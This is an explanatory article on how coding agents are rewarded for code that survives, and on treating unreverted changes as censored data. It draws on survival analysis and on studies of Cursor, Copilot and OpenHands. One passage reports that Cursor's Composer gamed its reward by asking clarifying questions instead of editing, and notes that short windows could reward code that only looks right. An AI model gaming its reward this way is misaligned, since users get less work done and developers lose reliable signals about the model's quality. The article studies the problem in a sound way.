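# Treating unreverted code changes as censored or unlabeled data in reward learning

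## What an unreverted change does and does not show

A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software project by itself, reading and editing files, running the tests and submitting the result. Developers can train such an agent on what later happens to its edits. An edit that the team has to undo counts against the behavior that produced it, and an edit that stays counts in favor. But some edits that have stayed so far are sound and others hold a defect that nobody has hit yet, and the project's history looks the same for both. Statisticians call such data censored when the question is how long something takes to happen, and unlabeled when the question is which class a case belongs to. Reward learning can borrow from work on both kinds of data.

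### Merges, reverts and rewards

Most software teams keep their code in a shared repository and record each modification as a commit. GitHub's *Pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Colleagues can discuss and review the proposal before it is merged into the shared code. From here on, a *change* is a merged commit or a whole merged pull request whose later history someone tracks.

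A *revert* is a later commit that undoes an earlier change without erasing it from the history. The version-control program Git records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, "often only a faulty one" according to its manual. GitHub's revert button, described in *Reverting a pull request*, likewise opens a new pull request that reverses the original merge. Reverts are easy to collect because each one leaves a dated record. However, a revert doesn't always indicate a defect, since a team may also withdraw good work, for example when a launch is delayed. The *failure event* is whatever observation one decides to count as evidence of a defect. It can be a revert, or a bug fix that someone has verified and traced back to the change.

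Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it acts as a rule for choosing actions. Given a task and the current code, it picks the next edit or command. The *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Often no simple formula yields that number, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to supply it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample outputs from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and train the language model to produce outputs that rate higher.

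A reward-learning pipeline built for human preferences can instead learn from whether merged changes are later reverted. Some coding products already reward edits that survive. If the labels contain mistakes, the reward model learns them, and training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

### Why a failure outweighs a silence

Later observation can show that code recorded as clean was defective, but it does not undo a confirmed defect. Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, studied this in 19 Apache projects with more than 4,000 defects. They labeled each class (a unit of Java code) in each release as defective or not, and they call a class "snoring" if it is labeled clean only because its defects are still dormant. In the BookKeeper project, a dataset built at release 8 labels one file clean in releases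 7 and 8, while a dataset built after release 11 labels the same file defective in both. The code in those two releases had not changed, but someone had found the bug in the meantime.

The strength of a clean record as evidence that a change is sound depends on the *time at risk*, which is how long, or how heavily, the change has been exposed to users, tests and later edits that could reveal a defect. A clean record is almost no evidence for a change merged this morning, because the change has had almost no chance to fail, but it is considerable evidence after a year of heavy use without a complaint.

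Code that survives is not necessarily correct. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories and counted a line as surviving if it stayed unmodified. A wrong line can survive by this measure because nobody runs it, and developers can replace a correct line when they expand a feature.

### Censored, or unlabeled

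An observation is *right-censored* when follow-up stops before the event has happened. The standard example is a medical trial in which some patients have not relapsed by the time it closes. The researcher has only a lower bound on their time to relapse, since any relapse must come after the last visit. A code change that merged on March 1 and is still clean on March 15 is right-censored in the same way. The record shows only that no failure event occurred in 14 days, which is not enough to label the change "correct".

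*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses a lung cancer trial to show why the time to an event matters. In the trial, 70 of 86 patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 54 of 78 after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The paper calls these shares potentially misleading because they ignore how long patients stayed in remission, which was a median of 232 days in one group and 402 in the other. Survival analysis keeps each patient in the calculation for as long as the patient is known to be event-free. Its two main quantities are the *survival function* S(t), the probability of getting past time t without the event, and the *hazard*, the rate at which events occur at a given age among cases that have had none so far.

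*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) defines *positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* as training a classifier on positive examples and unlabeled examples, where each unlabeled example is either a true negative or a positive that the labeling process missed. For example, medical records list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, but a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed.

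In this setting, a **positive** example is a change that was found defective, and an unlabeled example is a change with no failure event yet. The term can confuse readers used to positive rewards, because a positive label here corresponds to a negative reward.

In PU learning, the *class prior* is the overall share of positives. For code, this is the *eventual defect rate*, the share of changes that contain a defect, whether or not anyone has found it. The *labeling propensity* is the probability that a defective change has been identified by now. In survival analysis terms, let S(t) be the share of defective changes still undiscovered t days after merge. Sound changes are excluded because they have no defect to discover. The labeling propensity at age t is then 1 − S(t).

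### One thousand merged changes

Suppose an agent's 1,000 changes all merge on the same day and 200 of them (20%) have a defect. Each defect has a *discovery delay*, the time from merge to failure event, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The hazard among the defective changes is therefore constant, so a defect that is still hidden has about a 1.7% chance of surfacing in the next day, however old it is. The share of defects still undiscovered after t days is S(t) = exp(−t/60). Assume too that every discovery is genuine, that nobody reverts a sound change, and that a change's time at risk equals its age. Although all these numbers are invented and real delays can be messier, they show the size of the problem.

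| Days since merge | Defects found | Defects still hidden | Changes still clean | Share of still-clean changes that are defective | Success rate if every survivor counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 | 158 | 958 | 16.5% | 95.8% |
| 90 | 155 | 45 | 845 | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| 180 | 190 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | 81.0% |

The true success rate is 80% in every row. After two weeks S(t) is 0.79, so 158 of the 200 defective changes are still among the 958 that have not been reverted. Two weeks without a revert lower the probability that a change is defective only slightly, from 20% to 16.5%. Six months without a revert lower it to close to 1%.

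The fifth column follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the eventual defect rate. A change can be clean at age t in two ways. It may be sound, with probability 1 − π, and then it is certain to be clean. Or it may be defective and undiscovered, with probability π S(t). The chance that a clean change is defective is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

P(defective given clean at age t) = π S(t) / (1 − π + π S(t))

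At 14 days that is 0.2 × 0.79 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.79), or 0.165. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, use the same expression for online advertising, where the late event is a purchase after a click on an ad. For a user who has not bought anything yet, they multiply the prior probability of an eventual purchase by the probability that it would not have happened yet, then divide by the total probability of no purchase so far.

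The formula is simpler when written in odds. At merge, the odds that a change is defective are π/(1 − π), here one to four. Going t days without a revert multiplies those odds by S(t). With a mean delay of 60 days, the odds halve after about six weeks without a revert. The probability of a defect falls from 20% to 10% after 49 days and to 1% after 193 days.

The probability that an unreverted change is defective depends heavily on how quickly defects are discovered. If the mean delay before discovery were 600 days, as it might be for code that seldom runs, a change would still have a 15.6% chance of being defective after 180 days without a revert. So a rule such as "clean for six months means correct" is more reliable for some kinds of code than for others. The formula also assumes that π and S(t) are known. Estimating them is harder, because a low defect rate and slow discovery can both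 produce few reverts in recent data.

### What to do with the clean ones

Counting every unreverted change as correct is the easiest rule to implement. Its counterpart in positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is to treat every unlabeled example as negative. Bekker and Davis list this as the simplest and most naive assumption in the field, and note that people use it because it lets them run standard classifiers. At 14 days, the rule gives a success rate of 95.8% when the true rate is 80%, because it labels 158 of the 200 defective changes correct. In advertising, the delayed event is a success (a click) rather than a failure, so the same rule underestimates the click rate, as Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, a study of ad clicks at Twitter.

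The rule's bias can reverse rankings when agents' changes differ in age. Suppose an older agent has an eventual defect rate of 10% and its changes have been in place for 180 days. About 95 of its 100 defects per 1,000 changes have surfaced, so the rule scores it at 90.5%. The agent from the example has twice the defect rate but scores higher, at 95.8%, because its changes are only 14 days old. This error will tend to favor the most recently trained policy, since its changes are generally the youngest.

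One option is to leave changes unscored until they reach a set age. In the example, a 90-day wait still lets 45 defective changes count as correct, while a 180-day wait lets only 10 through but leaves the reward half a year behind the policy. How much this delay hurts depends on the field. Ktena and colleagues report that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in model updates could be very damaging. Coding work presumably changes far more slowly, but six months is still a long time in the life of a model.

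Falessi and colleagues tested a narrower version on real software data. They removed from the training set the classes labeled clean in the most recent release and kept the defective ones. Recall (the share of truly defective classes that a classifier catches) rose by about 30%, as did several other measures. Removing one more release could help further, but removing more than that hurt performance because the classifiers had less data to learn from, and the data was older.

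Keeping early failures while discarding early survivors skews the dataset toward failures. In the example, doing this at 14 days leaves 42 failures and no successes. Katzman and colleagues (2018) warn in *DeepSurv* that discarding right-censored cases can bias a model. Chen (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that this is because cases with no event yet may have features that explain why the event has not happened. For code changes, those features could be small size or good tests, which a reward model ought to learn about.

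The remaining option is to model the delay, keeping every change and giving a clean record more weight as the change ages. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) pairs a model that predicts whether a click will ever lead to a purchase with a second model of the time between the two. Chapelle's intuition is that a click without a purchase should count as a negative once the elapsed time exceeds the predicted delay, and should be left out when it is too early to tell. The formula above applies this idea gradually. A change that is clean at 14 days enters the data as 83.5% sound and 16.5% defective, and one that is clean at 180 days enters as 98.8% sound. At 14 days, adding the 42 known defects to 16.5% of the 958 clean changes gives the correct total of 200 defects.

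Evidence that such corrections help comes mainly from advertising, and it is mixed about which correction works best. In live tests at Twitter, Ktena and colleagues measured 55% more revenue per thousand requests with a corrected loss than with the naive one. In their offline tests, Chapelle's delay model did best with a simple linear predictor on a public dataset, but it did worse than every other correction they proposed with a deep network trained on Twitter's own data.

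The correction is also only as accurate as the delay curve it assumes. If defects take 60 days on average to surface but someone assumes 30, they would infer from the 42 defects discovered in the first two weeks that there are about 112 in all, and estimate a success rate of 88.8%. That is closer to the true 80% than the naive 95.8%, but still almost nine points too high.

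## How coding agents are trained on surviving code today

Several companies already train coding models, or choose between them, based on what developers do with the output. Where the observation period is public, it ends somewhere between ten seconds after a suggestion appears and the moment a pull request merges. This is too early to catch defects that take weeks to surface.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

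Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and Composer is the company's own model for that agent. Composer does most of its reinforcement learning in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the model attempts coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and earns reward for correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice. A simulated session can reproduce the computer well, but not the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on interactions with live users, as *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) explains.

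Each cycle starts with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) answering ordinary requests. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor's data pipeline condenses billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these sessions into reward signals. Cursor then uses these signals to update the model's weights. If the new version passes the company's test suites without a significant regression, Cursor releases it to users, and the next cycle collects data on it. A cycle takes about five hours.

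In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users, the method improved Composer 1.5. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit must last to count as persisting. They also don't give a formula for the reward, though they note that part of it derives from the edits the model makes.

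They report that feedback typically arrives within an hour of the suggested edit, because most interactions are short. An hour is long enough for a developer to notice that the agent misread the request or that the code crashes on the first run, but far too short to find most defects that survive a first look. In the earlier example of 200 defects with a mean discovery delay of 60 days, the expected number discovered in the first hour after merge is 0.14. Many of Composer's edits have presumably not even been merged within an hour of being suggested.

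Cursor retrains quickly because reinforcement learning works best on *on-policy* data, meaning data from the same version of the model that the update will change. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. At one checkpoint every five hours, a label that took 90 days to mature would apply to a policy up to 432 checkpoints old.

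The policy loses no reward for anything that happens after the reward window closes, such as a defect that surfaces a month later. Composer has already exploited gaps of this general kind. At one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, and Cursor changed the reward. Nobody has shown that Composer learned to write code that only looks right for an hour, but this reward would not discourage it.

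Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. That seems right for failures that users notice within the feedback window. The company expects this window to grow as agents take on longer background tasks and users check in every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but would concern a finished piece of work.

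### Shorter signals: acceptance and retention

Cursor Tab, which suggests the next edit while a developer types, learns only from whether developers accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with three values: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The production reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate.

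Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step, but it learns almost immediately whether a user accepts each suggestion. The acceptance data is therefore uncensored, although acceptance is only weak evidence that the code works.

Even acceptance needs a cutoff, because some users do nothing. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a worked example from the open-source reinforcement learning project RLinf, sets it at ten seconds. The editor plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user edits something else. A good suggestion that a developer spends twelve seconds reading is therefore recorded as rejected. This rule treats inaction as failure, while scoring every unreverted change as correct treats it as success, but both assign a definite label before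 the user has done anything.

GitHub originally optimized Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, which risked favoring lots of short, simple suggestions. Shengyu Fu explains in GitHub's *The road to better completions* that the team now also optimizes for accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that a developer accepts and then keeps. A new model raised this measure by 20%, which Fu describes as more of each suggestion "staying in your final code".

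The post gives no time limit for "final", but the source code of VS Code, Microsoft's editor, contains a schedule. In Microsoft's commit *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, the editor counts the surviving characters of an accepted suggestion after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, then stops. According to a comment in the code, this timing matches GitHub's inline completions. If GitHub's figure uses the same schedule, the last check for "retained" code comes 15 minutes after the suggestion is accepted.

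The same code records in each report whether the developer has switched to another branch (a parallel version of the project). According to a comment in the code, reports made after a switch should probably be ignored. If the editor stops tracking a document early, the code cancels the remaining readings. The 15-minute figures therefore cover only documents tracked for the full 15 minutes, which may differ from the rest. A separate tracker measures how much text came from AI and how much from the user. It can run for up to ten hours, but it resets at every commit.

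GitHub doesn't appear to use retention as the reward in its reinforcement learning. Fu describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. For next edit suggestions, a related Copilot feature, GitHub uses a large reasoning model as the grader, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether a response passes validation checks. GitHub uses data on user behavior later, when it decides which model to ship. The next-edit team trains dozens of candidates a month and compares the most promising ones on how often users accept or hide their suggestions. Choosing models this way can also build the errors of a short observation window into the product, though more slowly than training on the same data would.

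Cursor's own retention metric, the Keep Rate, may cover a longer period. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define it as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time, but they don't give the intervals. Cursor uses the metric in A/B tests of the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and context, and Heule and Katz don't describe it as a training reward. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error trace is a sign of dissatisfaction.

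### The OpenHands critic

The most detailed public account of learning from surviving code comes from OpenHands, which makes an open platform for coding agents. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a *critic*, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded. A critic can serve as a reward model or pick the best of several attempts.

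They split 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments. A segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares itself finished. Only 9,750 segments (6%) belong to a pull request whose merge outcome is known, and only 5,349 (4%) have a code-survival score, which is a ratio:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged diff / all lines that those commits added or modified

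The diff lists the lines that the pull request changes. If a segment contributes 120 lines and the developer rewrites 30 of them before merging, its survival is 90/120, or 0.75. A merge label is coarser because every segment in the pull request gets the same one, even a segment whose code was all replaced by later work. Survival scores are scarcer because they require tracing commits back to a segment, and Wang and colleagues left ambiguous cases unlabeled.

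The final diff is fixed at merge, so the segment in the example still scores 0.75 even if the team reverts the whole pull request the next morning. Survival here measures how much of the agent's work the developer kept while preparing the change, before users have had much time to run into a hidden defect.

To use the other 96% of segments, the researchers defined 24 *rubric features* that an observer can judge from the conversation alone. Thirteen describe problems in the agent's behavior, such as insufficient testing or misunderstood intent. Nine describe the user's reaction, including overall sentiment and requests to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 model annotated the segments without seeing what became of the code. The critic, which has about four billion parameters, then learned jointly to predict the rubric features on every segment and success only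 on segments with an outcome label. Under this *semi-supervised* objective, segments without an outcome label still contribute to training but are not treated as successes.

Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where unit tests decide success, predicted real outcomes no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, so chance is 0.5. These critics reached 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival.

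Among critics trained on real data with rubrics, the best one with survival labels scored 0.69, compared with 0.58 for merge labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better signal. However, they tested each critic on its own kind of label, so the two scores are for different prediction problems, and without rubrics the scores are nearly equal (0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merge). The survival result also depends on the threshold for success. The score is 0.69 when a segment counts as a success only if all its code survived, but 0.54 when it counts if at least half survived.

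A fairer comparison has both critics choose from the same eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with tests. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, choosing at random solved 57.9%. With rubrics, the survival critic solved 73.8% and the merge critic 72.1%. Without rubrics, the survival critic solved 63.6% and the merge critic 57.1%. Survival labels did better in both cases, but adding rubrics made more difference than the choice of label. With rubrics, the survival critic's gain over random choice was 15.9 points on these 148 tasks, but only about 4.7 points over all 500, since no critic can help where all eight attempts succeed or all fail.

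Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a coding model directly on segments whose code survived in full, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on an equally large set chosen by the critic gave 47.8%, and training on a random set gave 46.2%. The best result solved 19 more tasks out of 500 than the original model, so chance could explain a good part of the gain. Still, it is direct evidence that filtering by pre-merge survival can improve a policy at least a little.

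In one of their side results, SWE-bench attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others, but in the real-world data the difference was one point, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute the weaker effects in the real-world data to noisy labels and the difficulty of assigning credit across a long conversation. The early cutoff may also contribute, since the harm from skipped tests tends to show up only after the code is in use.

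Outcomes before merge are still useful because many agent pull requests are never merged. Cursor reports that in June 2026, 67% of pull requests from one-turn conversations with its cloud agents were merged, compared with 59% from conversations with twelve or more turns.

### The windows side by side

| System | What counts in favor | When observation ends | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLinf example | User presses Tab | 10 seconds | Reward |
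| Cursor Tab (Jackson and colleagues) | User accepts the suggestion | At the user's response | Reward |
| VS Code (Microsoft) | Accepted characters remain | 15 minutes | Product measurement |
| Cursor Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Favorable user response | Usually within an hour | Reward |
| Cursor Keep Rate (Heule and Katz) | Agent's code remains | Fixed intervals, lengths not given | A/B tests |
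| OpenHands critic (Wang and colleagues) | Lines remain in the merged diff | Merge | Critic labels, choice of training data |

None of these accounts describes a model of discovery delay, a weight that depends on a change's age, or any other correction for censoring.

Some of the systems avoid part of the problem by checking every edit at the same age. If each edit is checked after exactly 15 minutes, a new model gains no advantage from having younger edits, so the ranking error in the earlier example of two agents does not arise. Whether an edit was kept for 15 minutes is also fully observed, but censoring becomes a problem again when someone treats survival to that point as evidence that the code is sound.

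The OpenHands score isn't even measured at a fixed age. A pull request that merged after ten minutes and one that stayed open for three weeks of review can both score 1, although the second had far more chance to fail. Labels are missing from that dataset because nobody could tie an outcome to the segment, not because too little time had passed. The semi-supervised objective therefore addresses missing attribution but doesn't account for how long each change was observed.

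Teams that don't train live could more easily wait to see whether code changes are reverted. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, most current use of user feedback is still offline, meaning developers extract signals from old interaction logs for a later round of training. They could hold those logs for a few months before training on them. If the logs have timestamps, developers could also calculate the age of every edit, which they would need to correct for censoring.

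## Choosing the failure event, the unit and the clock

A team that keeps its logs long enough to see what happens after merge must still choose which later event counts as a failure, which piece of code the event happens to, when the clock starts and stops, and what the clock measures. These choices change the measured failure rate a great deal. For merged code from Devin, a coding agent that developers give whole tasks, three studies from 2026 report rates of 3.7%, 14.5% and 38.0%. All three took their pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025.

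### What counts as a failure

The broadest choice of event is any later edit, which Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used in *Will It Survive?* They followed each line that a merged pull request added until a later commit changed or deleted it. By the end of 2025, at least five months after merge, later commits had modified 38.0% of Devin's lines and 34.5% of the lines from human pull requests, with every pull request weighted equally. They treat these edits as neutral. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues sorted 5,303 modifying commits by purpose and estimated that about one in four fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. Counting every edit as a failure would therefore mislabel about three in four of these commits.

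One commit from that study shows how much depends on the definition. The commit, titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. All 128 lines count as modified if any edit counts, but only 17 do if the edit must alter the structure of the code, and not just names, values or formatting. A keyword rule classifies the commit as a bug fix because its title starts with "fix:", while two of the three language models that classified it called it an improvement.

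Using reverts as the failure event requires matching each revert to the change it undid. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 90-day revert rates of 6.1% for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin's and 11.5% for those written by humans. Kraishan searched later commits to the file that each pull request changed most and flagged any whose message looked like a revert. The method as described doesn't check that the revert undid that pull request rather than another edit to the same file. So it is safer to say that 14.5% of Devin's pull requests had a revert in their main file within 90 days, and in a busy file that revert may have nothing to do with Devin. Kraishan also notes that searching commit messages misses code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert.

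*When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 2.66%, but it may not measure reverts after merge. It is the share of 33,580 agent pull requests that "contain at least one reverting commit". A commit inside a pull request is normally part of the proposal, so it would undo earlier work before the merge. The sample also probably includes unmerged pull requests, because it is almost the same size as AIDev's selection of popular repositories, which holds 33,596 agent pull requests, and only 24,014 of those merged according to Kraishan's data. However, the paper describes the reverted changes as ones that teams judged unsuitable after integration. Because this is unresolved, the 2.66% shouldn't be compared directly with Kraishan's rates.

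Their analysis of why reverts happen is more useful for designing a reward, because it shows how often the reason is something other than a bug. They read 500 reverting commits and attributed 22.13% to functional incorrectness, 22.33% to unintended side effects and overengineering, and 17.71% to code quality.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, use the strictest test. They count a later pull request as a candidate fix if it merges into the same repository within 30 days, is labeled a fix in AIDev, and edits at least one of the same files, excluding boilerplate such as changelogs. A candidate fix followed 22.9% of agent merges. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of the pairs by hand, and a language model labeled the rest, for whether the later pull request fixed the specific change introduced by the earlier one. Only 4.5% of agent merges had such a *verified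 fix*, so treating every candidate as a real fix would be wrong about four times in five. One researcher rechecked 30 of the model's positive labels on agent merges and agreed with 27, which lowers the estimate to about 4.1%.

| Author | Lines with any edit by the end of 2025 (Rahman and colleagues) | Pull requests with a flagged revert, 90 days (Kraishan) | Pull requests with a verified fix, 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
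|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 24.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 22.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 35.0% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 30.5% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 38.0% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Humans | 34.5% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

A different agent does best in each column. Copilot has the fewest edited lines. Codex has the lowest rate of flagged reverts but the highest rate of verified fixes. Claude Code has the lowest rate of verified fixes, though this is based on two pull requests out of 63. Some of these differences may be due to chance or to the different windows and repository filters, and none of the raw rates compares agents within the same projects. The human figure for verified fixes also covers a slightly shorter period, in which the agents' combined rate was 3.7%. Within repositories that had both agent and human merges, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as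 high for agents as for humans.

### Line, hunk or pull request

A revert usually removes a whole pull request, but an edit may touch only one line of it. A larger unit is more likely to contain a change. In *Will It Survive?*, a *hunk* (a block of consecutive added lines) counts as modified once any of its lines changes, and a file counts as modified once any later commit touches it. For Devin, 38.0% of lines, 52.5% of hunks and 91.5% of files were modified, so a file-level label would mark nearly all files as failures.

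The measured rate of change also depends on how the units are weighted. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a repository with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The rate is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

A study that uses the line as its unit also has to track each line through later commits. If a developer inserts ten lines at the top of a file, everything below moves down, and a tool that follows line numbers will report changes that never happened. When Rahman and colleagues checked such a tool by hand, only 35.9% of the modifications it reported were real. A tool that follows each line through moves and renames was right 98.7% of the time.

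The pull request seems the natural unit for a reward based on reverts and verified fixes, because the policy produced it and the team accepted it as one piece of work. Line-level history is still worth keeping, since it can show which part of a large pull request caused the failure.

### When the clock starts and stops

Time zero is when a change is merged into the project's main branch. Before that, reviewers still expect to alter the code, and afterwards anyone who uses the project can run into a defect. The OpenHands survival score covers only the period up to the merge.

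Finding the merge takes some care because the commit identifiers in the agent's own log may not appear in the project's later history. In the follow-up study, 2,575 of 2,794 pull requests were merged by squashing or rebasing, both of which write new commits to the main branch. A search for reverts of the logged identifiers could therefore find nothing.

For a clean change, the clock stops when somebody last checked it. Researchers either check all changes on one date, as Rahman and colleagues did on December 31, 2025, or follow each change for the same length of time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used 30 days and dropped every merge they couldn't follow for that long, which cut their agent sample from 6,774 to 4,505. Over the period covered by both the agent and human data, this method gives verified-fix rates of 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans. When they instead kept the recent merges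 and counted each for as long as they had observed it, the 30-day rates rose to 4.5% and 2.6%.

The last time a change could be checked may be well before today. Kraishan's lookups failed for 991 of 30,721 pull requests because the repositories or pull requests had disappeared or become legally inaccessible. Rahman and colleagues lost one repository that went private and another whose owners rewrote its history. A script that reports "no revert found" in such cases wrongly treats missing data as evidence that the change was not reverted. Observation can also end early because a refactoring replaces the code, which is a competing event, not a failure.

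### Days or executions

Time at risk is easiest to measure in days, but days don't expose a defect unless somebody runs the code. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, built this idea into software reliability models in the 1970s. He modeled failures against *execution time*, the time a program spends running, instead of calendar time. In his basic model, the expected number of failures after execution time τ is

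μ(τ) = N(1 − exp(−φτ))

where N is the number of failures expected in the end and φ is the rate at which each one surfaces per unit of running time. The earlier example of 1,000 merged changes has the same form, with N = 200 defects and days in place of running time.

To put that example on an execution clock, suppose each defect surfaces once in 6,000 runs on average, so that code running 100 times a day has the 60-day mean delay assumed before. Two changes merged two weeks ago, and neither has shown a defect. One is in the login path and runs 1,000 times a day, and the other is in an export feature and runs ten times a day. A defect in the login code would have stayed hidden through 14,000 runs with probability exp(−14,000/6,000), or 9.7%. For the export code, with 140 runs, that probability is 97.7%. If each change started with the same 20% chance of a defect, Bayes' rule now puts that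 chance at 2.4% for the login change and 19.6% for the export change, whereas the calendar clock gives 16.5% for both.

If a defect shows up only on unusual inputs, the number of distinct users may be a better measure than the number of runs. A nightly job that processes the same file a thousand times is hardly more likely to fail than one that processes it once, whereas a thousand users bring many different inputs and settings.

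A change's exposure to users begins when it is deployed. A change that merges on March 1 but ships on March 29 has no users for the first four weeks, so its lack of failures over that time reflects only tests and other developers' work. If failures rise in proportion to use, 14 days of a gradual rollout at 1% of users are equivalent to 0.14 days at full exposure.

Exposure also has to match the failure event. Users will notice a crash, but only a developer who reads the code will notice that it is overengineered. If reverts for poor design count as failures, exposure has to include later visits to the file by other developers.

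The studies of agent code described above all measure time in days, because public repositories don't show how often code runs. A company that trains an agent on its own software could use a better measure, such as requests, users or releases, which it may already log.

### One set of code, 88 analyses

The most thorough test of these choices is the follow-up study by Rahman and colleagues. They identify nine decisions that a study of merged code must make:

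- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to keep
- which unit to count, and with what weight
- what counts as a modification
- how to infer its purpose
- whether to compare code across repositories or only within them
- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it

One study started from 2,802 merged pull requests, 1,470 by agents and 1,332 by humans, and ran 88 survival analyses with different combinations of trackers, files, units, definitions of a modification and scopes of comparison. It then repeated these analyses with other ways of calculating uncertainty and, where the data allowed, other observation windows. It examined purpose and authorship separately.

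Each of the 88 analyses yields a *hazard ratio*, the hazard of modification for agent code divided by the hazard for human code. A ratio significantly above 1 means that agent code gets modified sooner than human code, and one significantly below 1 means that it lasts longer. Half the analyses cover Devin, and the other half cover Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees.

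| Agent code | Comparison | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Errors clustered by repository: longer / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents | Across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents | Within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

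Across repositories, Devin's code is modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses if every line counts as an independent observation, but in only 3 if the errors are clustered by repository. Clustering accounts for the tendency of lines in one project to change together, often in a single commit. For one estimate of 0.90, it widens the 95% confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The researchers also shuffled the author labels 500 times to see what chance alone would produce, and getting three "sooner" results was unremarkable (p = 0.35).

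Within repositories, no clustered analysis detects a difference between Devin's code and human code. This is weak evidence that the two last equally long, because only 31 repositories contain both. With so few, the comparison can reliably detect a difference only if Devin's hazard is below about a third of the human hazard or above about three times it.

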